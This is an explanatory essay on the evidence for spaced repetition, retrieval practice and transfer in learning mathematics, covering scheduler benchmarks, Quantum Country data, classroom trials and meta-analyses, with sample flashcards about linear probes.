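Despite FSRS's steady improvement, every version scores worse on the benchmark than a moving average that simply raises its forecast after recent successes and lowers it after recent failures. The moving average has a log loss of 0.337 (lower is better). FSRS-7 moves ahead when the test includes same-day reviews. FSRS-6 does beat predicting each user's average success rate every time, which gives a log loss of 0.395. Given one success and one failure, FSRS-6 and the moving average each assign the success a higher probability about 70% of the time. A large neural network that also uses answer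 times and related cards does so 83% of the time.

The moving average can't replace FSRS, because it ignores the interval and so can't determine when a card should come back. Most reviews in the logs also took place near dates that some scheduler had chosen, so the logs can show little of a good forgetting curve's advantage. Still, the benchmark measures only how accurate the predictions are, not how efficient the scheduling is, and it has no result for SM-2. In the thread *Regarding the road-map*, a user quotes a developer who found in experiments that FSRS-6 with default parameters didn't schedule better than SM-2.

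SuperMemo, which sells a competing program, rejects log loss as a measure of a scheduler's precision and prefers its own "Universal Metric". The FSRS team applied that metric to 19 users in *FSRS vs SM17*. FSRS-6 had an average error of 0.029 with fitting and 0.082 without it, against 0.044 for SuperMemo's SM-17. An adversarial algorithm in the test scored 0.001, so a good score on this metric doesn't prove much. Both sides also have a stake in the result. A newcomer with no review log gets the default settings and probably shouldn't spend long choosing an algorithm.

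### What Quantum Country's readers remembered

Matuschak and Nielsen (2019) wrote Quantum Country, an online textbook on quantum computing with flashcards built into the text. They put 112 questions into the first essay and emailed readers when it was time to review them. After a correct answer, a question comes back in five days, then two weeks, then a month, and the interval reaches four months after five successful reviews. A mistake moves the question back one step.

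Most early readers who had reviewed everything six times averaged about 54 days of "demonstrated retention" per question, the longest gap between two reviews after which they still answered correctly. The reviews took about 95 minutes, on top of roughly four hours of reading. A later group of 83 readers completed five rounds on a faster schedule. Matuschak reports in *After five repetitions, most Quantum Country readers reach at least 1 month* that the typical reader in that group had reached a month on 95% of the questions and 150 days on the median question.

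Matuschak and Nielsen originally described this growth as exponential returns on effort. Matuschak later warned, in *Plots of demonstrated retention exaggerate exponential benefit of practice*, that the review schedule produces much of the pattern. A reader who could remember an answer for two months can't demonstrate that if the program repeats the question after five days.

Experiments that withhold reviews provide better evidence. In 2019, Matuschak and Nielsen delayed some readers' reviews of eight questions by two weeks. Accuracy fell from 91% to 87% among the 25 readers who had to wait and rose from 89% to 96% among the 16 who reviewed as usual, with margins of error of three to five points. Matuschak's *Without review, most Quantum Country readers forget at least a third* describes a 2020 experiment with nine questions. Most readers who went a month without review missed three or more,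 while most who kept reviewing got all nine right.

But readers who had waited only five days did no better than those who had waited a month. In *Accuracy rates for withheld Quantum Country questions were roughly equal*, Matuschak reports a median of five correct answers after five days and six after a month. The experiment therefore shows a benefit from practice but doesn't trace a forgetting curve. The readers were also still reviewing the other questions, some of which drew on the same knowledge.

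Most readers never built up these long records. Matuschak reports in *In 2019H1, 29% of QCVC readers who finished the in-text level* that, among those who had answered nearly all the questions while reading in spring 2019, 29% went on to the one-month level. The figure for a later group was 25%. Readers also grade their own answers, and in *To what extent do people “lie” when self-grading spaced repetition prompts?* Matuschak doubts some of the perfect scores from the first reading.

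The records of these self-selected users show that people who want to remember the details of a technical text, and who complete the reviews, can manage it with less than half as much time reviewing as they spent reading. The records don't show how the people who stopped would have done, or whether anyone could use the answers in a calculation. In *Effects of the mnemonic medium on reader memory*, Matuschak himself reports strong evidence that people who complete the reviews remember the material, only "emerging" evidence that they would otherwise remember much less, and none yet for other subjects.

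### Writing cards for mathematics

Some Quantum Country questions hint at their answers. Matuschak gives the example of multiplying the matrix *X* by itself in *Quantum Country’s high recall accuracy rates may mask forgetting because of cuing*. The question suggests that the result is special, and the identity matrix is an obvious guess. After two months, readers got 86% of questions with hints right, but only 76% of those he judged to have none. They got 48% right on questions about the entries of particular matrices. There are no hints in the middle of a calculation, so a card should test a fact in roughly the way the work will require it.

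Each card should also contain only one idea. Heaton (2026), in *Improve Your Flashcards*, explains that when an answer has several parts, a learner may get half of it right and not know how to grade it. Either grade then gives the scheduler bad information about half the material. In *How can we develop transformative tools for thought*, a set of notes on Matuschak and Nielsen's essay, vihaan3 adds that cards should connect to one another and that people should learn something before they memorise it.

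A *cloze deletion* is a sentence or formula with a piece missing. It is quick to make and suits definitions and formulas, though the surrounding words can become a hint. A small problem tests whether the learner can carry out a procedure, but after a few reviews they may just remember the answer, so it helps to change the numbers occasionally. For proofs, Rice's *Deliberate practice for learning proof-based math* suggests attempting the theorem, looking in the book for a hint when stuck, and making a card for the missing insight. A card that asks for the whole proof would contain too many ideas.

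The newcomer studying linear probes might write these four cards:

| Type | Front | Back |
|---|---|---|
| One idea | A probe separates true from false sentences well on new data. What remains unknown about the model? | Whether it uses that information |
| Cloze deletion | The derivative of the log loss with respect to a weight is (*p* − *y*) × [...] | The activation that the weight multiplies |
| Small problem | Activations 2 and −1; weights 0.5 and 1; constant 0. Find *p*. | *z* = 1 − 1 = 0, so *p* = 0.5 |
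| Key step of a proof | Why can a probe with 4,000 weights usually fit any labels on 500 sentences? | The 500 equations for the weights are almost always independent, so they have a solution whatever values of *z* the labels require |

The last card is useful only to someone who has already worked through the argument, since anyone else would just be memorizing a sentence. If the newcomer keeps failing a card, rewriting it is probably better than changing the scheduler's settings. On Quantum Country, 12% of the questions accounted for half of the long-term lapses.

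### School mathematics after fifty years

People also review things by using them. One of Wozniak's SuperMemo curves falls only to 58% over four years, and he thinks this may be because people used the knowledge in everyday life. The best-known evidence about this in mathematics covers a much longer period.

In 1991, the psychologists Harry Bahrick and Lynda Hall published *Lifetime Maintenance of High School Mathematics Content*. Bahrick tested more than 1,000 people on algebra. Some had just finished a school course and others had taken one up to 74 years earlier, according to AFT's *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?*. He also asked about their other courses, their grades, and how much mathematics they used at work or did for fun. He checked the grades with schools where he could.

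People who later took college mathematics at or above the level of calculus had forgotten very little algebra after 50 years, even without further practice. People who had done equally well in the school course but took no college mathematics fell almost to the level of guessing. Grades and entrance-test scores best predicted how much people knew, but had almost no effect on how fast they forgot it, according to the abstract reproduced in Kitchen Table Math's *Remembering math forever* (2013).

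The people who took calculus chose to, so they may have liked mathematics more, understood algebra better than their grades showed, or used it later in ways they didn't remember when asked. Bahrick and Hall also compared different people at different ages instead of following the same people, so changes in schools and in who took algebra could affect the curve. Their questions about grades and later use reduce these problems but don't remove them. Grades had little effect on the rate of loss, which makes it harder to argue that the calculus students remembered more simply because they were better students.

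It's also unclear which part of the later courses helped people remember algebra. A calculus student gets a lot of spaced retrieval from rearranging equations several times a week for months, but also learns new reasons why the algebra works. Bahrick emphasised the longer period of study. Education Week's *Psychologist Examines Retention of Mathematical Knowledge* (1991) reports his argument that spreading the learning over more time could greatly increase how much people remember for life.

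On any of these interpretations, using material in later work can replace much of its scheduled review. Ordinary flashcard schedulers don't account for this. Skycak (2023), in *Hierarchical Spaced Repetition (HSRS)*, notes that the mathematical models of review spacing he knows of treat each item as independent, whereas topics in mathematics are highly connected. His alternative gives learners partial credit for reviewing a simple skill when they practise a harder one that includes it.

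A newcomer who trains probes every week will compute many dot products and can soon delete any card about them. The card about 4,000 weights and 500 sentences is worth keeping, because the newcomer may not need it for months.

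## Experiments on retrieval practice and spacing

Review software combines retrieval practice with spacing, so its users' records can't show how much each contributes. Experiments can separate the two. To measure the testing effect, researchers have some students recall material while others reread it. To measure the spacing effect, they give all students the same practice and vary only its timing.

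### Rereading against recall

Roediger and Karpicke (2006) ran a classic experiment on recall, reported in *Test-Enhanced Learning*. They gave 120 undergraduates two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters, each containing 30 ideas. The students read each passage for seven minutes, then reread one of them for another seven. They spent the same amount of time writing down everything they could remember of the other passage. They recalled about 70% of it and got no feedback on what they had missed.

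A third of the students took a final test after five minutes, a third after two days and a third after a week. The table shows how much of each passage they recalled.

| Delay before the final test | Passage read twice | Passage read once and recalled once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

Students who reread the passage remembered more after five minutes than students who practiced recalling it, but clearly less on later tests. The difference at one week was large (*d* = 0.83). Extra exposure can't explain the advantage of recall, because students who reread saw the whole passage again, while those who recalled it went over only the part they could remember.

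In a second experiment, 180 other students spent four periods on a single passage. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 7, how well they expected to remember it in a week.

| Schedule | Times read | Expected memory | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four periods of reading | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Three of reading, one of recall | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| One of reading, three of recall | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

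The students who read the passage fourteen times were the most confident and remembered the least. A first attempt at recall improved retention by 16 percentage points. Two more attempts added only five points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

However, the group that recalled three times spent 35 minutes on the passage, while the group that only read it spent 20, because each recall period lasted ten minutes and each reading period five. The extra time may have widened the 21-point gap, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the first experiment gave both methods equal time and still found a large effect.

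### Averages across many experiments

Later work has confirmed the basic result many times. *Spacing and Task Complexity in Mathematics Learning* (Murray, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of York, cites two of the main meta-analyses. Rowland (2014) pooled 159 studies and found an average benefit from testing of *g* = 0.50. Yang and colleagues (2021) found almost exactly the same benefit in classrooms, although some of their comparisons were with no further study, which is easier to beat than rereading.

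The effect can be much larger for isolated facts. In an experiment by Karpicke and Roediger, students learned Swahili words until they could translate each one once. A week later, students who had then stopped studying a word remembered its translation 33% of the time. Further rereading raised this only to 36%, but repeated recall raised it to 80%.

A 1999 meta-analysis of spacing by Donovan and Radosevich found an average effect size of 0.46 across many kinds of task. In 2021, Latimier and colleagues compared spreading out attempts at recall with making them all together. They found an average effect size of 1.01 in favor of spreading them out, or 0.74 after correcting for publication bias. The correction removes about a quarter of the effect, which is a good reason to be careful with the other averages too.

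Psychologists disagree about why gaps between study sessions help. One theory is that a new attempt makes the learner retrieve the memory of the earlier session, and that a harder retrieval strengthens the memory more, provided it succeeds. If so, a gap can be too long as well as too short. Another theory is that people stop paying attention when they see the same thing repeatedly in one sitting, and some eye-tracking evidence supports this. Murray thinks the first theory has the best support, possibly in combination with others.

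### The results for mathematics

Most of these experiments used words or prose. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) collects the studies that used mathematics. It separates experiments that taught one or a few skills on their own from those that changed the practice schedule of a whole course.

| Comparison in mathematics | Studies | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
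|---|---|---|---|
| Spaced or massed practice, all studies | 27 | 0.28 | 0.19 to 0.38 |
| Spaced or massed practice, isolated skills | 10 | 0.43 | 0.18 to 0.68 |
| Spaced or massed practice, within a course | 17 | 0.24 | 0.16 to 0.32 |
| Testing or restudy | 7 | 0.18 | −0.07 to 0.44 |

Spacing helps with mathematics, but less than the general averages would suggest. An effect size of 0.28 puts the average student who spaced their practice ahead of about 61% of those who massed it (did it all in one session). Both groups do the same number of problems, so even a small gain is worth having.

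The difference between isolated skills and courses could be due to chance, but we also have good reason to expect a smaller effect in a course, because later material reuses earlier skills. Students who do all their differentiation problems in week three will differentiate again in week eight as part of harder problems, so the "massed" group gets some spaced practice anyway. When courses space practice, they also mix old topics with new ones, which should itself help, so the 0.24 doesn't measure the effect of spacing alone.

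The isolated experiments were mostly brief. The most common design had one day between sessions and a test a week after the last one, and several experiments used a simple procedure for counting arrangements. Murray and colleagues found no results near or below zero among the small studies in this group, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Formal tests didn't detect a problem, but with ten studies they could easily miss one.

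The delay before the test matters here, as it did in the sea otter experiment. Rohrer and Taylor had students do ten counting problems either in one session or in two sessions a week apart. The two groups did not differ reliably on a test one week later, but after four weeks the students who had spaced their practice did much better. In a similar experiment by Rohrer and Pashler, the benefit of spacing appeared after only one week. A learner who judges the two schedules by how they feel at the end of the week may well conclude, wrongly, that spacing does nothing.

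### What counts as restudying mathematics

The result for testing is much less certain, because the confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.44, which is compatible with a useful benefit and with none. The whole interval is below the 0.50 that Rowland found across all subjects, so the effect may be smaller in mathematics, but this is based on only seven studies.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what the comparison group should do. If students are learning that *mashua* means "boat", restudying means looking at the pair again. In mathematics, people usually practise by solving problems, which already involves recalling a method, so a researcher who wants a comparison without recall has to replace the problems with something else.

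Fazio compared recalling how to multiply fractions with following worked examples. Students who followed examples did better on an immediate test, but those who had to recall the procedure did better after a delay. Roediger and Karpicke found the same reversal. Dirkx and colleagues gave secondary-school students a text on calculating probabilities. Those who alternated reading with tests remembered more facts and applied the procedure better than those who only read.

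Those two results are encouraging, but the others bring the average down. Removing a study of quizzes for nine-year-olds raises the average to 0.24, but the interval still includes zero. About 42% of the comparisons tested students within a day, when the benefit of recall may not have appeared yet. Such early testing could be hiding an effect, although Murray and colleagues found no feature that reliably explained the differences between studies.

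Surprisingly few experiments in mathematics have compared testing with restudy. Yang and colleagues' large review included 14 studies of mathematics or statistics, but only two made this comparison. Murray suspects that researchers assumed the benefit of testing would hold in mathematics and went straight to questions such as how many tests to give.

The same problem affects the research on spacing. Students doing homework can look at their notes, and for about half of the course results in the meta-analysis, it is unclear whether they did. In one of the isolated experiments, every student practised with a sheet of solved examples beside them. Someone who copies a method from a sheet three times over three weeks has spaced their practice but may have recalled very little.

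### Trials in university courses

The trials most relevant to an adult learning technical mathematics come from the University of Louisville, where psychologists and engineers have changed the timing of quiz questions in real courses. Lyle, Bego and colleagues (2020) varied the number and timing of questions on each topic in a precalculus course for engineering students (*How the Amount and Spacing of Retrieval Practice Affect the … Retention of Mathematics Knowledge*). At the end of the course, students did better on topics with more questions and on topics whose questions were spaced out. Four weeks later, only spacing still made a difference.

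In *Retrieval Practice and Spacing*, Hopkins, Lyle and colleagues describe what appears to be the same trial in more detail. They chose 32 topics, such as simplifying expressions with fractional exponents. Each topic had three or six questions, which were either all on one quiz or spread over three, the first in the week of the lesson and the others two and four weeks later. Every student had some topics on each schedule, and different students had different topics spaced, so the result could not come from strong students or easy topics.

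A month after the final exam, 51 students took a test that didn't count towards their grade. They answered 59% of the questions correctly on topics with spaced quizzes and 54% on the others. Doubling the number of quiz questions had no measurable effect. So a learner with time for six problems on a topic might do better to solve three over a month and spend the remaining time on something else. The five-point gain is modest, however, and the test included only students who had completed every quiz and gone on to the next mathematics course.

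*Spaced Retrieval Practice Imposes Desirable Difficulty in Calculus Learning* (Lyle, Bego and colleagues, 2022) tested the same idea with 180 calculus students and 24 topics. Each topic had three versions of one question. Spacing again improved results on a test at the end of the semester, but students did slightly worse while practising, averaging 78% on spaced quiz questions and 81% on massed ones. On the first question about a topic, the averages were 74% for spaced and 80% for massed. By the third, scores on the spaced questions were equal or slightly higher.

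The first-question gap is odd, because students met that question on the same quiz under both schedules, so spacing gave them no extra time to forget. Students who saw three versions in one sitting may have worked out the method on one and then corrected the others. If so, some of the apparent disadvantage of spacing came from the quiz format.

The final questions differed from the practice questions only in details such as coefficients, exponents and variable names. The trial therefore shows that students could still carry out a procedure several weeks later, but it doesn't show that they would recognise when an unfamiliar problem needs it. The results of a much larger school project, with 1,050 students in 52 classrooms, are consistent with this. *Improving STEM K-12 Learning Using Optimal Spaced Retrieval*, by Carvalho, Cao and colleagues, found that spacing worked best when students repeatedly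 practised the same knowledge, and that it mainly helped them to remember.

The Louisville method has worked less well outside mathematics. In *Single-paper meta-analyses of the effects of spaced retrieval practice*, Bego, Lyle and colleagues (2024) tested it in nine introductory science, engineering and mathematics courses. According to Bego, in *Helping Students Remember*, every course used three questions on each of 24 topics, either on one quiz or spread over five weeks. Only calculus for engineers and chemistry for health professionals showed a significant benefit. The average effect across all nine courses was significant, but not when the researchers left out calculus. The calculus course may be the one that Lyle and colleagues had reported in 2022, in which case it isn't a second confirmation.

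The meta-analyses suggest that mathematics is less suited to spacing than other subjects, so the quizzes themselves may better explain the calculus result. The calculus students mostly had to work out an answer and type it in, whereas a student can often answer a multiple-choice question by recognising the right option. Bego and colleagues list the question format among the possible reasons, along with whether students read the feedback and how much they studied outside the quizzes.

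Even in calculus, a small amount of spacing may not help much. Beagley and Capaldi mixed older problems into students' calculus homework, and final exam results were about 3% better, a difference that could have been due to chance. Murray notes that Beagley and Capaldi described changing only five to ten percent of an assignment.

### Does complexity weaken the effects?

Proofs and derivations are more complex than a short prose passage. In 2015, van Gog and Sweller argued that the testing effect shrinks, and may disappear, as material becomes more complex. They defined complexity as the number of interacting elements, as cognitive load theory does, and their claim fits that theory well. A novice who gets stuck trying to recall a long derivation has retrieved little for the practice to strengthen, while a worked example would have shown them how the steps fit together.

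Karpicke and Aue replied that the theory hadn't defined these interacting elements well enough. This is a serious problem, because researchers who can't measure complexity in advance can explain any missing testing effect by calling the material complex. In 2024 experiments in the cognitive load tradition, Chen and others treated connected prose as complex and unconnected sentences as simple. By that standard, the passages about the sun and sea otters were complex, yet they produced one of the best-known testing effects in psychology.

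The evidence on spacing also conflicts. Donovan and Radosevich found smaller spacing effects for more complex tasks. But when Chen and colleagues taught people the product rule in calculus, spacing helped adults who had never studied calculus, for whom the rule should have been more complex, and made no difference to school students with a solid foundation in it. The gaps in the calculus experiments were only about five minutes long, so the results may have more to do with rest than with remembering something for weeks.

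Murray tested the question directly in four experiments, using tasks that nobody could have learned before. In one, students added two numbers, divided the sum by three and squared the result. Some students practiced in one session and others spread their practice over three days. Everyone took a test a week after their last session.

| Experiment | Task | Massed practice | Spaced practice |
|---|---|---|---|
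| 1 | Two-step procedure | 56% | 70% |
| 1 | Three-step procedure | 61% | 73% |
| 2 | Two-step procedure | 66% | 85% |
| 2 | Five-step procedure | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | Sorting numbers by four separate conditions | 77% | 76% |
| 3 | Sorting numbers with a branching flowchart | 64% | 63% |
| 4 | Five-step procedure | 86% | 91% |
| 4 | Sorting numbers by five separate conditions | 79% | 91% |

The second experiment gives the clearest result: students found a five-step procedure much harder than a two-step one, yet spacing added about 20 points in both cases. However, students could finish one step before thinking about the next, so they never had to keep all five in mind, and the longer procedure may not have been more complex in van Gog and Sweller's sense.

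The third experiment was meant to deal with this. To use the flowchart, students had to remember what they had already checked, because the meaning of each condition depended on the one before. But spacing didn't help with either task, so the gains couldn't be compared. Murray suspects that the students confused two very similar sets of rules. In the fourth experiment, students learned one set alongside an arithmetic procedure, and spacing helped again. The gain was larger for sorting (12 points) than for the procedure (five), but the difference could be due to chance. Murray's discussion describes the trend the other way round.

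None of the four experiments found reliable evidence that complexity changes the spacing effect, but they were too small to rule it out. Murray calculated that detecting the expected difference would take 218 people, and each analysis had between 63 and 80. All four experiments were about spacing, so they do not settle the original argument about testing. On present evidence, a learner has no good reason to give up spaced practice when the mathematics gets harder, and has some reason to study a full solution before trying to reproduce it.

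### Using these results when studying alone

Backchaining can easily lead to massed practice. A newcomer learns partial derivatives in one afternoon because a linear probe requires them, gets the code to run and moves on. Reading a textbook and doing each chapter's exercises right after reading it also masses practice. In both cases, the learner can space out the practice without adding any hours.

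The Louisville schedule is easy to copy. On the day the newcomer learns to differentiate the log loss, they work one example by hand. They work a second two weeks later and a third two weeks after that, with new activations and weights each time. They keep their notes closed until they have an answer, then check it and study the solution if they were wrong. The second attempt will probably go worse than it would have on the first day, but that doesn't mean the method is failing. Emeny and colleagues found that massed practice made students overconfident about a later mathematics test, while students who had spaced their practice judged themselves realistically. Realistic judgement is especially useful to someone with no teacher to correct them.

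There is strong evidence that closing the book and writing down what one remembers helps with learning definitions and explanations in words. The evidence is weaker for procedures, where the learner usually chooses between solving another problem and reading another solution. Fazio's results suggest that reading solutions helps more at first and solving problems helps more later.

The experiments don't establish how well retrieval practice and spacing work for a 35-year-old who studies in the evenings. Most participants were schoolchildren or undergraduates learning material that someone else had chosen. The longest delays in the mathematics studies were about five or six weeks, while a researcher may need an idea again after a year. The Louisville students also had deadlines, and in the calculus course the quizzes and final test together counted for 7% of the grade. When another team offered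 students optional practice in statistics, those on the spaced schedule dropped out much more often. An adult who spreads practice over three sessions but attends only one would have done better to do all of it in that session.

The experiments also don't establish the best gap between study sessions for a particular piece of mathematics. Murray asks whether a student should review a new multiplication fact, such as 12 × 11 = 132, as soon as a new calculus rule, such as the chain rule. Current models of spacing can't be used to answer this because they don't account for the complexity of the material.

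## Experiments on whether practice carries over to new problems

In the Louisville calculus trial, the final questions were nearly the same as the practice questions. Research problems are rarely that similar to earlier exercises. Psychologists test how far practice carries over by changing something between the practice and the final test, and the results depend heavily on what they change.

### Near and far transfer

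Transfer is *near* when the new task resembles the old one and *far* when it doesn't. Those words are vague, so in 2002 the psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci listed six ways the context of the new task can differ from that of the old one. The table applies their list to a newcomer who has learned from a paper that a linear probe with too many weights can fit random answers.

| What changes | Near transfer | Far transfer |
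|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | A probe on another layer | A medical study with more variables than patients |
| Place | The same desk | Another laboratory |
| Time | The next day | A year later |
| Purpose | Another exercise | Deciding whether to publish a result |
| Social setting | Working alone | A team meeting |
| Form | Another written question | A remark in a talk |

A new task can be similar to the practiced one in one respect and different in another. Carpenter (2012), in *Testing Enhances the Transfer of Learning*, sorts experiments on recall by whether they changed the time, the test format or the knowledge domain. Pan and Rickard (2018), in the main meta-analysis, *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, use a stricter definition that doesn't count a change of time or place alone as transfer.

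Barnett and Ceci also divided transfer into three steps: recognising that something you know is relevant, recalling it, and carrying it out. A newcomer looking at a perfect training score could fail at any of these. They might not think to compare the number of weights with the number of training examples, they might forget what the comparison implies, or they might miscount. Textbook exercises mostly practise the last step, because students can tell from the chapter title which method to use.

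In the early twentieth century, Edward Thorndike and Charles Judd disagreed about when practice on one task helps with another. Thorndike held that it helps only to the extent that the tasks share *identical elements*. Judd thought that someone who learns a *general principle* can use it on tasks that look quite different. If Thorndike was right, training twenty probes will help with the twenty-first but do little for the medical study. If Judd was right, understanding why 4,000 weights can fit 500 arbitrary answers should help with both.

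### The fortress and the tumour

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published the best-known experiments on this question in 1980 and 1983. They gave students a medical problem in which rays strong enough to destroy a patient's tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About 10% of students thought of this without help.

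Other students first read a story about a general attacking a fortress. The roads to it were mined, and a large force would set off the mines, so the general split his army into small groups that arrived by different roads at the same time. About 30% of these students then solved the tumour problem. When the experimenters said the story might help, about 75% solved it.

So nearly half of the students could use the story but didn't think of it until someone gave them a hint, even though they had read it only minutes earlier. A researcher has to recognize without a hint that a technique is relevant, and may have read about it a year ago.

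Gick and Holyoak then tried to make the principle easier to extract from a single story. They asked students to summarise the story, stated the principle outright, or added a diagram, but none of these helped much. Giving students two stories with the same solution and asking how they were alike worked better. In one such story, firefighters surrounded a burning oil well with small hoses. The share of students who solved the tumour problem without a hint roughly doubled, from about one in five to a little under half. Stating the principle also helped when students read two stories, though it had barely helped with one.

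Students who described the shared principle well were also much more likely to solve the problem. They may just have been better at such problems, but that explanation is less likely to account for the benefit of a second story, which was found by comparing groups. This benefit fits Judd's theory, though people seem to need more than one example before a principle helps them much.

### Does recall help more than rereading?

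Gick and Holyoak's students read their stories but did not practice recalling them. To test whether retrieval practice improves transfer, Pan and Rickard pooled 192 effects from 122 experiments with 10,382 participants, nearly all of them university students. Every experiment compared recall with another way of reviewing the material, usually rereading. The average effect was *d* = 0.40 in favor of recall, with a confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.50.

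| What changed on the final test | Effects | Average *d* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A related word as the cue | 27 | 0.61 | 0.25 to 0.97 |
| The format, such as multiple choice instead of recall | 56 | 0.58 | 0.43 to 0.73 |
| Applying the material or drawing an inference | 41 | 0.32 | 0.09 to 0.56 |
| A new problem that needs a practised procedure | 18 | 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.65 |
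| The question and answer swapped roles | 33 | 0.22 | −0.02 to 0.45 |
| Material studied but never practised | 17 | 0.16 | −0.10 to 0.43 |

The effects are largest when the new problems differ least from the practiced ones. Application and inference questions, such as asking students who have studied how brakes work how to improve them, are closer to what a researcher needs. Pan and Rickard's abstract lists these questions among those with the greatest transfer, but their effect of 0.32 is below the overall average, though still reliably above zero.

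The average for new problems combines two very different sets of results. In medical training, where students practised procedures such as resuscitation and then met a slightly different patient, the effect was 0.59. In experiments with worked examples, it was about 0.05. In one of those, students looked for faults in electrical circuits, probably the closest task in the meta-analysis to applied mathematics. However, the students who practised on problems got no feedback, while the comparison group studied full solutions, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of solving a problem and then checking the answer.

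Swapping the question and answer made little difference with pairs of words, where practice in one direction improved recall in the other by 0.72. With longer facts, the benefit was only about 0.06. Students who had practised recalling that Operation Overlord began in Normandy were hardly better at recalling who led it than those who had reread the material.

Hughes and Thomas (2023), in *Retrieval practice and verbal-visuospatial transfer*, found the same thing with names and diagrams of molecules. Practice in drawing a molecule's diagram from its name didn't help people name the diagram two days later any more than copying out both did. In their last experiment, the molecules belonged to families whose names followed rules that students could work out. Recall practice then helped with the reverse question and with molecules that students had never seen. A theorem's proof also connects its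 conditions to its conclusion, so a learner who understands the proof may depend less on the direction they practised.

How much a method helps people remember is a poor guide to how much it helps with transfer. Pan and Rickard could measure the benefit for both repeated and changed questions in 81 comparisons. The average benefit for repeated questions was 0.68, and the benefit for changed questions was smaller in 56 of the comparisons. The two benefits were at best weakly related.

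### When transfer happens

Pan and Rickard found three features that predicted transfer.

*Response congruency* means that the practice question and the new question have the same answer. For example, a student practises recalling that the word for a measurement's consistency is "reliability". The final test describes a man who weighs a stone three times on the same scale and gets three different readings. The student has to say what the scale lacks, and the answer is again "reliability".

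In *elaborated retrieval practice*, students do more than give a short answer and check it. For example, they might recall everything related to the question, explain the answer in their own words, or read a full explanation afterwards. Transfer was positive in 36 of the 40 cases where students got extensive feedback, such as a full explanation. Showing only the correct answer, as many flashcards do, had no reliable benefit overall. On application questions it was associated with worse transfer, although few studies tested this.

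The remaining feature was success during practice, with the effect on transfer rising by about 0.06 for every additional ten percentage points that students got right.

The experiments being compared also differed in other ways, so it isn't certain that any of the three causes transfer. For instance, high practice scores may partly reflect easier material.

Publication bias has probably inflated the average too. Small experiments reach statistical significance only if their measured effects are large, and Pan and Rickard found larger effects in small experiments than in large ones. They fitted a line relating each effect to its *sampling variance*, a measure of noise, and used it to estimate the effect at zero variance. The slope was 3.86. An experiment with two groups of 40 people has a variance of about 0.05, so the line predicts an effect about 0.19 larger than in a very large experiment.

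| Features present | Estimated *d* before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither of the first two | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Elaborated retrieval practice | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Same answer | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.56 |

After the correction, plain recall of short answers gives essentially no advantage over rereading when the new question has a different answer. A second method, which assumes various degrees of bias, put the advantage between −0.12 and 0.17. Small experiments can also have larger effects for reasons other than bias, such as closer supervision, so the corrected figures aren't exact. But the extra benefit of each feature barely changed under either method, which is more useful to know when deciding how to practise.

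### From bats to submarines

The most impressive result comes from Butler (2010), in *Repeated testing produces superior transfer of learning relative to repeated studying*. In the third of his experiments on transfer, 20 students read six passages of about 600 words each. They then reread three of the passages three times. For the other three, they answered questions three times and saw a full correct answer after each attempt.

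One question was how echolocation helps a bat judge the distance and size of an object. The answer is that the echo takes longer to return from a distant object and is weaker from a small one. On the final test a week later, students had to explain how a submarine using sonar can tell that something is moving towards it. They had to work out that the echoes would return sooner each time and grow stronger. Students did much better on topics they had practised by recall (*d* = 1.17).

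That figure came from only 20 people, so it could easily have been a fluke. *The Testing Effect and Far Transfer* (van Eersel, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment with Butler's materials. Among the 28 students tested after a week, the effect was 0.97. FORRT's atlas of replications lists this as the only attempt to repeat Butler's study, and as a success.

van Eersel and colleagues also noticed that the comparison was unfair. The feedback picked out exactly the ideas that the final test would require, while students who reread had to find them among everything else in the passage. In a second experiment, with 54 students, some passages came with rereading plus four short statements containing the same information as the feedback. Recall beat plain rereading by about 25 percentage points, but beat rereading with the statements by only about 11, with a confidence interval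 from 2 to 20. In effect sizes, the advantage fell from about 0.85 to 0.42.

In this experiment, each round of questions on a passage also took longer, about five minutes compared with about three and a half for rereading with the statements and two for plain rereading. Students who spent longer on the questions didn't gain more from them, but slower students may differ from faster ones in other ways, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from the extra time.

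Butler's experiment has a more basic limit for anyone hoping to use old knowledge in research, because it doesn't test whether the students would have thought of bats on their own. Matuschak points out that Butler told them the final questions were related to what they had studied. The submarine question even mentions that bats do something similar, so in Gick and Holyoak's terms, every student got the hint. The experiment is still good evidence that recall, with explanations, helps people remember an idea and adapt it.

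In one experiment in *Does the Combination of Spacing and Testing Promote Transfer Beyond Either Strategy Alone?*, Uner (2021) found no improvement from spaced review on either type of question. Uner concluded that retrieval practice and spacing both have limits when students want to use knowledge in new ways.

### Two cards on one theorem

Suppose the newcomer has learned a theorem about systems of linear equations in which every right-hand side is zero. If there are more unknowns than equations, the system has a solution in which not every unknown is zero. Here are two cards about it:

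| Card | Front | Back |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A system of linear equations has only zeros on the right and more unknowns than equations. What follows? | It has a solution in which not every unknown is zero |
| Application | Does the theorem apply to (a) *x*² + *y*² = 0; (b) *x* + *y* + *z* = 1 and *x* + *y* + *z* = 2; (c) finding a change to a probe's 4,000 weights that leaves its total *z* the same for all 500 training sentences? | Only to (c), which has 500 linear equations in 4,000 unknowns. (a) isn't linear, and (b) has non-zero right-hand sides |

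The statement card should work well for remembering the theorem and for answering the same question in different words. The results on longer facts suggest that it will do little to help a learner answer the reverse question of which conditions guarantee a non-zero solution. *Does test-enhanced learning transfer for triple associates?* reports that learning from tests is so specific that the most efficient approach is to practise every combination of question and answer. A learner has time to do this for a central theorem, but hardly for every line in a textbook.

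The application card makes the learner check a theorem's conditions against real cases, and the back explains the answer. Like any problem on a flashcard, it needs new cases from time to time. Its main weakness is that the card names the theorem, so the learner never has to think of it.

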